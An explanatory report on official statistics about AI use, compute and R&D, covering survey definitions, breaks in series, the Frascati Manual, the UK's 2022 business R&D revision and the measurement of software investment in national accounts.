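# Official statistics on AI compute, use and capability, and how to keep them valid over time

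## What official statistics on AI measure, and what makes a series comparable over time

Official statistics on artificial intelligence (AI) are figures that public bodies publish about how much AI computing power exists, how widely people and firms use AI, and what AI systems can do. The first official surveys with questions on AI date from the late 2010s, and the US Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey has included such questions only since September 2023. Governments want these figures, like those on employment or trade, to see what is changing, how fast, and where.

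Published estimates of AI adoption differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares several estimates for late 2025. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These estimates could all be correct because they count different things.

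### What makes a figure official

An official statistic is a figure that a public body produces under published methods, with legal safeguards for independence and confidentiality. The usual reference for these standards is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under them, statistical agencies choose their methods on professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, and release results impartially. Agencies must keep data on individual people and firms strictly confidential and use it only for statistics. They may draw on administrative records as well as surveys, which matters for AI because an electricity meter or a provider's log may be better evidence than a manager's survey answers from memory.

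The European Statistics Code of Practice sets the standard for official statistics in the European Union. NCZI's *European Statistics Code of Practise*, a page from Slovakia's health-statistics centre, lists the Code's criteria for published figures: relevance, accuracy and reliability, timeliness and punctuality, coherence and comparability, accessibility and clarity. Article 12 of Regulation 223/2009 gives these criteria the force of law, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *European Statistics Code of Practice*. For AI statistics, relevance and comparability cause most of the problems, because a figure has to cover the technology people use now and still be comparable with the figure from three years ago.

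Companies that publish estimates have none of these obligations. Ramp, a US corporate-card company, reported in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) that 46.6% of businesses used AI, based on their spending. Payment records are hard evidence of spending, but they miss free tools, the businesses whose spending Ramp can see are not a random sample of the economy, and Ramp can change or drop its index at any time. Researchers are usually more open about their methods. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarises a survey that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions and found that 69% of firms used AI. The official surveys don't have identical wording across these countries, but no law requires the researchers to repeat their survey every year.

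Official statistics can also measure the wrong concept. Ramp, which has its own index to promote, had complained for a year that the Census Bureau's figure was too low. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), written by economists with no such index, also concluded that the Bureau's original question had missed a good deal of AI use.

### Compute, use and capability

AI compute means the specialised chips and surrounding systems that train and run AI models. A statistical office can measure it by counting the chips, adding up their speed in arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS), or metering the electricity they use. AI use means deployment by firms, workers or households, whether they report it or a provider records it. AI capability is what a system can do on defined tasks, so measuring it requires testing systems rather than counting them.

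Compute, use and capability are poor stand-ins for one another. A data centre in one country may serve customers in ten others, so the amount of compute in a country is a poor guide to how much its residents use AI. Capability can jump when a developer releases a new model while the share of firms using AI stays flat. A firm that replaces a weak chatbot with a far stronger one will answer yes in both years when a survey asks whether it uses AI.

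Official statistics are most developed for AI use, so most of the vocabulary comes from business surveys. The terms need little adjustment for compute, where a list of data centres replaces the list of firms, or for capability, where test items replace survey questions.

### From a concept to a published number

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in July 2026 that around 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from around 12% in September 2023. To measure the concept of AI use by businesses, ONS needs an operational definition, which is a rule for sorting firms into users and non-users. It counts a business as a user if the business reports at least one technology from a list: large language models, visual content creation, data processing and image processing by machine learning, robotics, and other AI technologies. ONS asks about these technologies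 in a voluntary fortnightly survey, which 38,637 businesses answered in the round of 15 to 28 June 2026. It then weights the answers to represent all the businesses the survey covers and publishes the result as a percentage.

Each step loses information. The rule counts a firm where somebody drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a factory that inspects every part by machine vision. ONS acknowledges that its headline figure treats all reported uses as equivalent, and in June 2026 it added a question on extent. Only 10% of the businesses that used AI said they used it extensively. The share of firms using AI could defensibly be reported as 35%, or as about 3.5% if only extensive use counts, and whoever writes the rule makes that choice before any firm responds.

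### Three ways to define AI

The rule is hard to write because AI has no settled definition. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared one hundred definitions from the laws, strategies and agreements of 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions had a definition broad enough to include a sundial, and another third had none. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021), a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found no official statistical definition either, and listed nine working ones. Denmark's referred to software that "thinks", and Israel's to the quality that lets an entity function "appropriately and with foresight".

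The OECD's definition of an AI system, which its member countries revised in 2023, has the widest international backing. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" with explicit or implicit objectives that works out from its input "how to generate outputs". The outputs can be content, predictions, decisions or recommendations, and they can affect a physical or a virtual environment. Systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The definition covers both machine learning, where the system derives its model from data, and older knowledge-based systems, where people write the rules by hand. A tax office with a twenty-year-old expert system therefore has AI under this definition, even if its managers don't consider it AI. The OECD concedes that AI and other software lie on a continuum, with "no clear red line" between them.

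The core of the US statutory definition of AI, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), follows the OECD's earlier text of 2019 almost word for word. The definition became law on 1 January 2021, and an executive order on AI policy adopted it by reference in January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. The U.S. Code (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action.

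The OECD's 2023 revision made two changes that the US statute does not reflect. It dropped the requirement that people define a system's objectives, since a system can learn objectives from its training data, and it added "content" to the list of outputs. A letter drafted by a chatbot is plainly content under the OECD's text, but the US statute covers it only if it is interpreted as a prediction, recommendation or decision. Most readers would accept that interpretation, since a language model works by predicting the next word.

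Neither wording works well in a survey question. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, preferred a plainer definition to the OECD's for household surveys. It refers to technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity", and is meant for people who design questionnaires and train interviewers, not for respondents. The ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) advises against technical language in the questions, and warns that "Have you used AI?" often fails because people are unsure what qualifies. It also limits the aim to measuring conscious use, because people can't report using AI they don't know is in a product.

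Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses whether they use specific technologies, so they don't have to decide what counts as AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) lists seven for 2024: analysing written language, converting speech into machine-readable form, generating language or code, identifying objects or people in images, machine learning, automating workflows or assisting decisions, and moving machines physically. A firm that uses software to transcribe its calls counts as a user even if its manager wouldn't call that AI. The list needs updating as technology changes, and because the headline figure counts firms that use at least one item, adding items can raise it but never lower it. The St. Louis Fed, describing the same survey in 2026, counts eight technologies.

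### How a survey turns answers into an estimate

A sampling frame is the list from which a statistical office draws its sample. For businesses, it is usually a register. According to Eurostat (2025), the 2025 EU survey covered 157,000 enterprises out of about 1.53 million with at least ten employees and self-employed persons. National offices usually copy the register in the last months before the survey year, so an AI start-up that opens the following spring cannot be selected. Frames also leave out whole industries. The EU and British surveys both exclude finance and insurance. The US survey includes them, and Allen reports US adoption of about 30% in finance against 18% for all firms. Excluding these industries probably lowers the European and British figures a little.

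The statistical unit is what gets counted, such as an enterprise, a worker or a household. In mid-2026 ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses said they used AI. Some of that gap arises because the figure for people includes use for education, and some because staff use tools their employer does not report.

The reference period is the time that an answer covers. In June, a shop that uses AI only for its Christmas advertising would truthfully answer yes to a question about the past year and no to one about the past two weeks. In the ITU's comparison of household surveys, Britain asks about the past month, Eurostat about the last three months, and the UN Development Programme about the past twelve months, while Austria asks whether people have ever used AI tools.

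Weights set how much each answer counts in the total. Enterprise weighting counts every firm in the population once, while employment weighting counts each firm in proportion to its workers. The choice can change the result greatly, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment, on Allen's figures. If all of those firms used AI and no smaller firm did, the enterprise-weighted rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate 56.2%. Weights can also make an estimate unstable. ONS leaves businesses with fewer than ten employees out of some results because each response from such a small firm represents so many others.

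Non-response, when sampled units do not answer a survey, can bias an estimate. The June 2026 British survey had a response rate of 26.7%, and if firms that use AI were more likely to respond, its estimate that 35% of firms use AI is too high. Roughly calculated, the true share would be about 9% if none of the non-respondents used AI and about 83% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and weighting by size and industry removes some of the bias, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about the roughly three quarters of firms that did not reply. Incomplete answers from firms that do reply leave a smaller gap. In the US survey, about one respondent in ten answers "do not know" on AI.

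Cognitive testing checks what respondents take a question to mean. *Cognitive Interviewing*, from the US public health agency CDC, calls a question valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and cognitive interviews are a common way to check this. Interviewers put the question to a small, deliberately chosen group and then ask how and why each person answered as they did, according to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan. Statistics Sweden tested its AI definition on 15 firms and 5 public bodies. Respondents who did not work directly with digital technology tended to rely on the examples and skip the definition, according to the OECD's 2021 review. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it is still a problem because examples go out of date faster than any other part of a question.

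### Drift, breaks and splicing

Definitional drift is a change in what a term covers, in the questionnaire or in respondents' minds, while the series keeps its name. The OECD gives the example of optical character recognition, software that turns a scanned page into text. People once widely regarded it as AI and now mostly do not, although it still uses textbook AI methods. A firm could scan its invoices with the same program for fifteen years, answer the same question honestly each time, and go from being counted as an AI user to being counted as a non-user. Drift can also turn non-users into users. The ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of conference slides, points to the many tools that now integrate AI "or claim to", and a firm can change its answer from no to yes because a supplier has started calling the same software AI.

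A survey question can therefore keep the same wording and still come to measure something different. People's understanding of a list of technologies changes less than their understanding of the word "AI", but the list itself can become outdated. ONS found that the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6 between 2023 and 2026, and took this as a sign of fairly shallow adoption. That may be right, but a single large language model can now translate, summarise, write code and analyse data. A firm that drops a separate machine-learning tool and relies on such a model instead ticks fewer boxes, even if it is doing more with AI. ONS itself calls the count an imperfect proxy.

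The alternative is to revise the question. This creates a break in series, a point where a change of method makes earlier and later figures not directly comparable. Eurostat treats breaks as a normal result of improving its questions, and gives the improved questions new indicator codes, which "break time series". The US Census Bureau accepted a break in November 2025, when it reworded its AI question and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Changes in a survey's scope have the same effect on a smaller scale. The EU survey has included veterinary practices since 2021, which makes its population very slightly different from that of earlier years.

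Splicing joins two series across a break. The sound way is to run the old and new methods together for a while and compare the results. If the old question gives A and the new one gives B in the same period, the office can multiply every earlier figure by B/A or add B − A to each. Suppose the old question gives 8% and the new one 16% in the overlap, and the old question gave 4% two years earlier. Multiplying raises the earlier figure to 8%, which means adoption doubled, while adding raises it to 12%, which means adoption grew by a third. The overlap alone doesn't show which is right, because that depends on how much AI use the old question missed two years earlier, before the office asked the new one. If firms took up the missed uses late, for instance, multiplying overstates early adoption.

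An overlap also costs money and burdens respondents, but without one the office can only guess at the link between the old and new series. Sometimes it can recompute past figures from records it already holds. When the EU changed its classification of industries, Eurostat applied the new categories to its survey data for 2003 to 2008. This was possible because the firms' answers were still valid and only their grouping had changed, whereas an office can't recover answers to a question it never asked.

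Statistical offices can write questions that need less frequent revision. The ITU group compared questions about activities, such as generating an image, with questions about domains, such as education or work. Respondents recognise activities more easily, but the list of activities needs frequent updates. Domains change less often, though respondents may not connect a particular tool with a domain unless the question gives examples. The group wanted more cognitive testing before recommending either approach.

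### Four questions for any AI figure

Interpreting an official statistic on AI requires knowing how it is defined, whether that definition has changed, how the publisher collects the data, what is left out for confidentiality, and whether the figure can be compared with another country's. This applies to chip counts and test scores as much as to surveys.

Statistical offices suppress or alter some figures so that no one can work out a respondent's data. This practice, called disclosure control, matters most where a few large firms dominate, as they do in AI compute. Its effects are easy to overlook because they are mostly blanks, but it can also change totals. Eurostat leaves national data out of its EU aggregates when a country has flagged them confidential, and it publishes an aggregate once the countries with available data make up 60% of the relevant population and 55% of the number of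 countries.

National figures can each be sound and still not be comparable across countries. EU members share a model questionnaire, but Eurostat still warns of small differences in translation, reference period and the treatment of non-response. The differences between EU and US surveys were large enough to reverse the ranking. Surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States, while surveys of firms found more in Europe. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute the firm-level result largely to how each survey asked the question.

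## Research and development: the Frascati Manual since 1963

Governments had a similar problem with research and development (R&D) in the early 1960s. Scientists and engineers did R&D alongside teaching, testing, design and production, and countries had no common rule for separating it from this other work. In June 1963 the OECD met national experts in Frascati, Italy, and the meeting produced the *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, better known as the *Frascati Manual*. The manual reached its seventh edition in 2015, and statistical offices still rely on it.

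### The definition and its five criteria

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". Finding new uses for existing knowledge counts too. To qualify, an activity has to meet five criteria together:

- Novel. The work aims at findings that are new to the business and that its industry does not already use. Copying and reverse engineering don't count.
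- Creative. It pursues original ideas and goes beyond routine changes, and at least one researcher takes part.
- Uncertain. At the start, nobody can say precisely what the result will be, or what it will cost in money and time.
- Systematic. The organisation plans and budgets for the work, and keeps records of what it did and found.
- Transferable or reproducible. Other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if they are all colleagues in the same firm. Failed experiments qualify.

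These criteria describe the work without naming any technology. Speech recognition was once a research problem and is now something firms buy ready-made. The definition can be applied to both situations without rewording, unlike a list of technologies such as Eurostat's.

The drawback is that someone, usually an employee of the firm filling in the form, has to judge each project. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which sponsors the US survey of business R&D with the Census Bureau, lists respondents' differing interpretations of the definition among the known sources of error. It has no estimate of how large that error is.

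### Training methods, fine-tuning and data labelling

Designing a new training method for AI models is usually R&D. The manual's examples of software R&D include more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. The developers don't know at the start whether their method will beat existing ones. Their work can qualify even if they keep it secret, as long as they record the results. Novelty is harder to establish because AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so two laboratories could spend a year on the same idea and both honestly report it as new.

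Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller set of examples, to do a particular job better. An insurer that buys a model and fine-tunes it on its own claims letters is customising a product. The manual excludes customisation from R&D unless it adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. The insurer may be unsure whether the result will be accurate enough, but uncertainty is only one of the five criteria for R&D. Another is novelty, and a standard method isn't novel. If no existing method worked and the insurer's engineers had to devise one, that part of the project would probably count as R&D.

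Data labelling means attaching the answers that a model should learn, for instance by marking the pedestrians in street photographs. The manual excludes data collection unless it is an integral part of R&D. Marking photographs therefore counts as R&D when it is done for an experiment on a new vision method, but not when it is done to keep an existing product up to date, so a firm needs accounts for each project to report the work correctly.

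The most expensive borderline case is probably the final training run of a commercial model. The closest rules in the manual concern prototypes and first-of-a-kind plants. Work on a prototype is R&D until testing is satisfactorily completed. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, only the additional cost due to its experimental nature counts as R&D. By analogy with the power station, a developer would report only the additional cost of a training run over one that used established methods. That amount would be hard to calculate, and two developers could report very different amounts for similar runs.

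The creativity criterion also assumes that people do the research. A project in which AI agents run experiments for a researcher still fits the definition, but one without any researcher would not, no matter how new its findings were.

### Counting each project once

A national total needs a counting rule as well as a shared definition, because one organisation often pays another to do its research and both could report the same work. Under the manual, each organisation reports the R&D it performs itself and states who paid for it. The national total is the sum of these reports. The OECD groups performers into business, higher education, government and private non-profit sectors, and uses a fifth sector, the Rest of the World, only as a source of funds. R&D counts towards the country where it is performed, so work at a Californian company's London laboratory adds to the British total.

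If a carmaker pays a university £1 million to study batteries, the university reports £1 million of R&D performed with business funding, and the carmaker reports £1 million of R&D that it paid others to perform. Only the university's report enters the national total, because adding both would count the same £1 million twice.

NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* reports that companies performed $721.8 billion of R&D in the United States in 2023. The figure rises to $776.4 billion if it includes work they paid or subcontracted others to do, but universities and contractors would report much of the extra $54.6 billion as their own R&D. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, also from NCSES, gives the total R&D performed across all sectors.

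Separating the two kinds of report also makes it possible to compare them. In the 2023 survey, companies reported paying $38.5 billion to other companies in the United States for R&D, but performing only $27.7 billion of R&D for other US companies. These amounts should roughly match, but they differ by almost $11 billion. Contractors' bookkeeping may explain part of the difference. NCSES found contract research organisations that reported little or no R&D because they had recorded their customers' projects as a cost of sales. The survey also leaves out contractors with fewer than ten employees. A customer may also pay in December for work that the contractor does the following year.

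Figures on government R&D budgets also come from funders, and they record what a government sets aside rather than what laboratories later spend. In OECD countries, these budgets fell by 2.7% after inflation in 2025, according to OECD data (Gibson, 2026, *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*). By convention they exclude tax relief, which made up 18% of OECD governments' support for R&D in 2024, up from 6% in 2000. A government that replaced grants with tax relief of the same value would therefore appear to have cut its support.

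### What seven editions changed

The manual's central definition of R&D has hardly changed. *Definitions of Research and Development* reproduces the definition from an earlier edition, which refers to "creative work undertaken on a systematic basis" and "knowledge of man". The 2015 edition uses "creative and systematic work" and "humankind" instead. The OECD says the definition covers the same range of activities as before.

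Most of the changes in the 2015 edition were to material other than the definition of R&D. The edition covers the social sciences, humanities and arts more fully, and it uses terms closer to those of the national accounts, which now treat R&D as investment. The OECD also added chapters on collecting data in each sector and guidance on measuring tax incentives. In May 2026 the OECD still presented this edition as the international method.

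The Frascati Manual's classification of research fields can change between editions, through online annexes. The 2015 version has separate fields for nanotechnology and several kinds of biotechnology, but none for AI. An AI project may belong to computer science, electrical engineering or the field in which researchers apply it, so a country that wants a figure for AI R&D has to ask for it separately.

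Breaks in series occur even when the definition stays the same. The OECD marks them in its data tables with a letter flag beside the figure, but users have to look elsewhere for the size and cause of the break.

The same break in a series can affect some figures much more than others. Since 2018 the US survey has left out companies with less than $50,000 of R&D. In 2023 those companies would have added about $70 million, or 0.01%, to total spending, but about 4,500 to the number of companies with R&D. The survey counted about 30,000 companies with R&D in 2022. Counts of AI firms are likely to be just as sensitive to small thresholds.

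Respondents can also cause a break in a series. When companies reported their 2023 spending, some removed items that had never met the survey's definition of R&D. NCSES calls the resulting decrease "meaningful" but doesn't give its size, and it will not revise the figures for 2022 and earlier. Its *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts growth from 2022 to 2023 at 4.4%, but growth on a consistent basis must have been higher.

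The survey's designers had already tried to prevent such errors in 2009, when they replaced instructions on what to exclude with a series of specific questions. They did this because companies' own records did not always follow the survey's concept of R&D. Respondents reported amounts they could find in their accounts, and their answers led step by step to a figure that fitted the definition. Eurostat's questions about specific AI technologies serve the same purpose.

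### The UK revision of 2022

The United Kingdom had a much larger break, which was discovered because two sources covered the same activity. One was the annual ONS survey of business R&D, which sampled 5,400 businesses according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Revised business R&D statistics* (2022). The other was the spending on which companies claimed R&D tax relief from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The tax figure had long been higher than the survey figure and was growing faster.

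ONS (2022) linked much of that growth to the relief scheme for small and medium-sized firms. The scheme was open to companies with fewer than 500 staff and with turnover or assets below a set limit. The spending they claimed relief on rose from £6.5 billion in 2015–16 to £15.7 billion in 2020–21.

ONS concluded that its survey had sampled too few small businesses. It raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from £26.9 billion to £43 billion, according to *Is the UK economy more R&D intensive than we've thought?*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy* describes how ONS, as an interim method, worked with HMRC to identify the firms and industries missing from its figures, then scaled up and reweighted the estimates to allow for them.

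The Foundation gives the revision as £17.1 billion, but the two estimates for 2020 differ by £16.1 billion. A later update probably explains the discrepancy. In November 2022 ONS put business R&D in 2021 at £46.9 billion, almost £3 billion more than in 2020, as Research Professional News reported. That implies about £44 billion for 2020, £17.1 billion above the original estimate.

The increase was about 60%, and it did not reflect any additional research. It equalled roughly 0.75% of GDP, so much of the apparent shortfall against the government's target at the time, which was to raise all R&D spending to 2.4% of GDP, had been a measurement error.

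The government was cutting R&D tax relief for small firms when the revised figures appeared, and business groups immediately cited them as proof that those firms did far more research than ministers had believed. *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief* quotes the Federation of Small Businesses, which called the cut "economic vandalism".

The objection to the revision is that tax claims overstate R&D. Companies gain money by classing spending as R&D on a tax return but not on a survey form, so some claims will include routine software work or ordinary product design, by mistake or on purpose. If ONS uses tax data to correct its survey, the corrected figures may overstate R&D too.

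The objection has force, but only a great deal of exaggeration in the claims could cancel the revision. If a quarter of the £15.7 billion claimed under the small-firm scheme in 2020–21 had not been R&D, and ONS had accepted every claim at face value, the revision would be about £4 billion too large, and £12 billion of it would remain.

ONS later rebuilt the survey itself, and from the 2022 reference year it has drawn the sample directly from its main business register to represent small and medium-sized firms better. The new survey put business R&D in 2022 at £53.0 billion, compared with an existing estimate of £43.4 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK R&D may be worth far more than currently estimated* (2024). (The existing estimate is below the £46.9 billion already published for 2021, so those two figures probably come from different series.) The result supports the view that the old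 survey had missed a lot of research, but it isn't fully independent evidence because ONS still supplements the survey with HMRC data.

Tax records can also change for reasons that have little to do with research. HMRC provisionally estimated that the number of claims fell by 21% in 2022–23, to 65,690. It is unlikely that a fifth of the claimants stopped doing R&D within a year. Tax records can help find firms that a survey has missed, but they are a poor substitute for the survey.

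ONS did not correct the whole series, and the revised estimates allow comparisons back only to 2018. The old time-series dataset is still on the ONS website but has not been updated since the November 2021 release. Anyone who needs a longer series has to join the old figures to the revised ones. Adding £16 billion to the old figure for 2015 would be far too much, since tax data show that small firms claimed relief on only £6.5 billion of spending in total that year. Multiplying by 1.6 would add less, but it assumes that the survey missed the same proportion of R&D in 2015 as in 2020.

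The revision also complicates international comparisons of R&D, which ONS warns are difficult because economic structures and tax relief policies differ. A country without a tax relief scheme has no claims to check its survey against, so its figure might be too low for the same reason as the British one without anyone having noticed.

### AI in the US survey of business R&D

According to NCSES, the US survey has asked companies since 2018 how much of their R&D concerns AI. It describes AI as a branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent" and gives speech recognition, machine vision and machine learning as its main examples, with natural language generation further down the list. This wording is quite different from the OECD's definition of an AI system, so a national figure based on the OECD definition might not cover the same projects.

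Reported AI R&D has risen quickly. NCSES put it at $29 billion in 2021. For 2022, NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives $37.0 billion, or 5% of all business R&D. In 2023 companies performed $64.8 billion of AI R&D, $62.4 billion with their own money and $2.4 billion with money from others. This was 75% more than in 2022 and 9% of business R&D.

In *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed also put the share at 9% in 2023, up from about 3% in 2019, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). Their analysis appeared in November 2026 but covered only the years through 2023.

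The direction of change is credible, but the exact growth rate is less certain. NCSES flags the AI totals for 2022 and 2023 because more than half of each estimate comes from imputation and reweighting. Imputation fills in a missing answer, for example from the company's earlier reports or from similar companies. Reweighting gives more weight to the companies that replied so that they also represent those that did not. The law requires companies to respond, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) form, but only 71% gave a usable response to the 2023 survey.

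Some of the 75% increase may also come from changes in what companies label as AI. Companies classify their own projects, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 many had a reason to describe existing work as AI. The stricter reporting of R&D in 2023 would have made the increase smaller. The survey data are not enough to separate these effects from real growth.

Adding the AI figure to the figures for other technologies can also double-count spending. A company that designs AI chips may report the same spending under both AI and nanotechnology, and software overlaps with AI even more. The survey's categories can therefore add up to more than 100% of R&D.

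AI R&D is also highly concentrated. About 3,960 companies did some in 2022. More than half had fewer than 50 employees, and together these small companies accounted for less than 4% of the spending. Around 40 companies with at least 25,000 employees accounted for 48%.

This concentration leads to gaps in the published tables because NCSES applies disclosure control. In the 2022 table, NCSES withheld the AI amount for electronic shopping, transport and warehousing, and a residual group of service industries. Subtracting the published industries from the non-manufacturing total shows that these three together spent about $1.5 billion. If NCSES had withheld only one amount, the same subtraction would have revealed it exactly, so protecting one figure usually means withholding at least one more.

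Two laboratories with the same computing power can also report quite different amounts of R&D in a given year, because the survey's headline figure measures expenses. A laboratory that rents computing power can report the whole bill in the year it pays, whereas one that buys chips reports only their depreciation, spread over several years. In 2023 the headline figure included $26.6 billion of depreciation and left out $38 billion of capital spending on R&D operations. NCSES produces adjusted tables for comparisons with other countries.

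Company accounts are available much sooner than the survey results. The OECD's Short-term Financial Tracker of Business R&D follows the quarterly reports of 60 of the world's largest R&D investors. Gibson reports that their R&D spending grew by 13.9% after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, with increases of 23% in software and computer services and 20% in IT hardware and electronics. Spending grew fastest at Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics. But the tracker has no separate figure for AI, and company accounts don't follow the rule of counting R&D where it is performed. In the 2023 US survey, companies paid for and performed $137 billion of R&D abroad, on top of $635 billion at home. Company accounts usually combine the two, so the tracker can show that spending is accelerating but not in which country.

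## Software investment: why one rule gave very different national figures

Software has no equivalent of the Frascati Manual and its surveys. When national accountants began to record software as investment in the 1990s, they all followed the same short rule, but each office chose its own sources and assumptions. The results differed enough to make comparisons of GDP between countries less reliable.

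The rule comes from the 1993 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for calculating GDP. Under it, software is a fixed asset if a business expects to use it in production for more than a year, whether it buys the software or writes it. Large databases count as well. Before then, software counted as investment only if it came bundled with hardware.

GDP depends on whether statisticians treat software as a running cost or as investment. Suppose a bank buys a payroll program for £1 million. If statisticians treat the program as a running cost, they deduct the £1 million from the bank's output when they calculate what the bank has added to the economy. If they capitalise it, which means recording it as investment, they deduct nothing, and GDP is £1 million higher for the same purchase.

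Nadim Ahmad's *Measuring Investment in Software* (2003) put the effect of the new rule at about 1% of GDP in most OECD economies in the mid-1990s. But the effect varied widely between countries, and many observers doubted that the figures were comparable.

### What the task force found

The OECD set up a task force of 19 countries in October 2001, and Eurostat ran another alongside it. *Report of the OECD Task Force on Software Measurement* (Lequiller, Ahmad and colleagues, 2002) describes the members' answers to a detailed OECD questionnaire. Relative to GDP, Britain's software industry was 50% larger than Denmark's, but its recorded investment in software was less than a third of Denmark's.

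To see how much of this came from the statisticians' choices, the task force calculated an investment ratio for 14 countries. The ratio is software investment as a share of total business and government spending on computer services. Common definitions and methods should have produced fairly similar ratios, but the ratios differed widely. They are sometimes said to range from under 4% in the United Kingdom to over 70% in Spain, though these figures are more exact than the task force's chart, which plots the ratios without printing their values. According to the report, for every 100 spent on similar software services, the US accounts capitalised 100 and the French accounts 50.

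Lequiller and colleagues estimated that using common definitions and methods could change the level of GDP by more than 1%. *Towards More Harmonised Estimates of Investment in Software* (2003) tried two harmonised methods and found that either would change GDP by about 1% in some countries. This change is larger than the British R&D revision of 2022. *Comparing Labour Productivity Growth in the OECD Area* identified software as the most important problem in comparing countries' GDP at current prices.

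Some of the differences came from how offices fitted the new rule into their existing accounts. Canadian businesses had already reported some capitalised software, which Statistics Canada had counted as hardware. When the agency added software investment, it therefore deducted C$2.7 billion from hardware investment for 1998. The change raised GDP by much less in Canada than in the United States.

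Other differences came from a misunderstanding about originals and copies. When a software publisher writes a program and sells copies of it, the SNA counts both the original and the copies, much as it counts both a car factory and the cars. Some national accountants thought this was double counting and left out the originals. Canada excluded 99% of the labour costs of programmers and analysts in firms that produce software or embed it in their products, a share the task force considered too high.

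### Business surveys and supply-side estimates

The largest differences depended on whether statisticians started from the businesses that use software or from the supply of it. In the first method, they survey those businesses and add up the investment they report. In the second, they work out how much of the software supplied must have become investment.

Business surveys gave low figures because companies rarely capitalise software in their own accounts. Accounting standards allow a company to capitalise a program only once it is technically feasible, and cautious accountants interpret that strictly. Tax rules usually let companies deduct the cost at once, so companies have little reason to spread it over several years. In Austria, commercial law did not allow companies to capitalise software they had written themselves. Even Microsoft did not capitalise its large and valuable programs.

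The supply-side method starts with domestic sales of software and adds imports, trade margins and taxes. The statistician then subtracts exports, household purchases, maintenance, and copies that computer makers install on the machines they sell. The statistician also subtracts subcontracting, which would otherwise count the same work twice, as it would in R&D, and adds an estimate of the software that firms write for themselves, since it never appears in sales.

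Australia's supply-side estimate was seven times the amount businesses reported as capitalised, and Canada's was four times. France's was about a third higher, even though it left out a large part of the software supply. In the United States, businesses reported $11.8 billion in 1998, compared with a supply-side estimate of $123 billion. This comparison overstates the gap because the survey figure covers only software that businesses bought separately. In another comparison, for 1992, the national accounts estimate was $79.2 billion, still four times the business estimate of $19.7 billion.

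The supply-side method also has weaknesses. It gives a poor breakdown by industry, and several of the deductions are guesses. Canada assumed that half of the packaged software bought by computer manufacturers ended up inside their products, and the task force itself called that figure arbitrary. The US estimates left out international trade in software services, so they missed much of what Microsoft sold abroad. These errors are serious, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The surveys recorded what accountants had chosen to capitalise, which differed from what the SNA defines as investment.

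### Software that firms write for themselves

Own-account software, which a business produces for its own use, made up about a third of software investment in the countries that estimated it. It has no sale price, so national accountants value it by what it cost to make:

Investment = developers × average pay × share of time spent on new software × (1 + other costs ÷ labour costs)

Pay includes employers' social contributions. The number of developers leaves out those who write custom software for customers, because the sales figures already cover their work. The share of time excludes maintenance and management. Other costs include rent, electricity, materials and wear on equipment.

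Offices usually know roughly how many developers there are and what they earn, but few have good evidence on how developers spend their time. The United States, Canada, France and Italy all assumed that 50% of that time went on work that counts as investment. The assumption came from a study of 487 business organisations in a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm, a software engineer. The share in that study was 62%, but the US statisticians chose 50%, partly to emphasise that the estimate was approximate and partly because they had anecdotal evidence that the share had fallen as firms bought more packaged software.

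Later evidence mostly points to a share below 50%. Statistics Netherlands compared the method with a direct survey and concluded that 50% was too high. Eurostat-OECD's *Final Report on Intellectual Property Products* (2020) describes a 2009 Slovenian survey that found an average of 41% outside the computer industry. The share was 9% in organisations with ten or fewer employees and 48% in those with more than 500. ONS uses 50% for programmers, 35% for web designers and systems designers, and 15% for user-support technicians. But some multinationals told ONS they aimed to capitalise about 80% of their software professionals' time.

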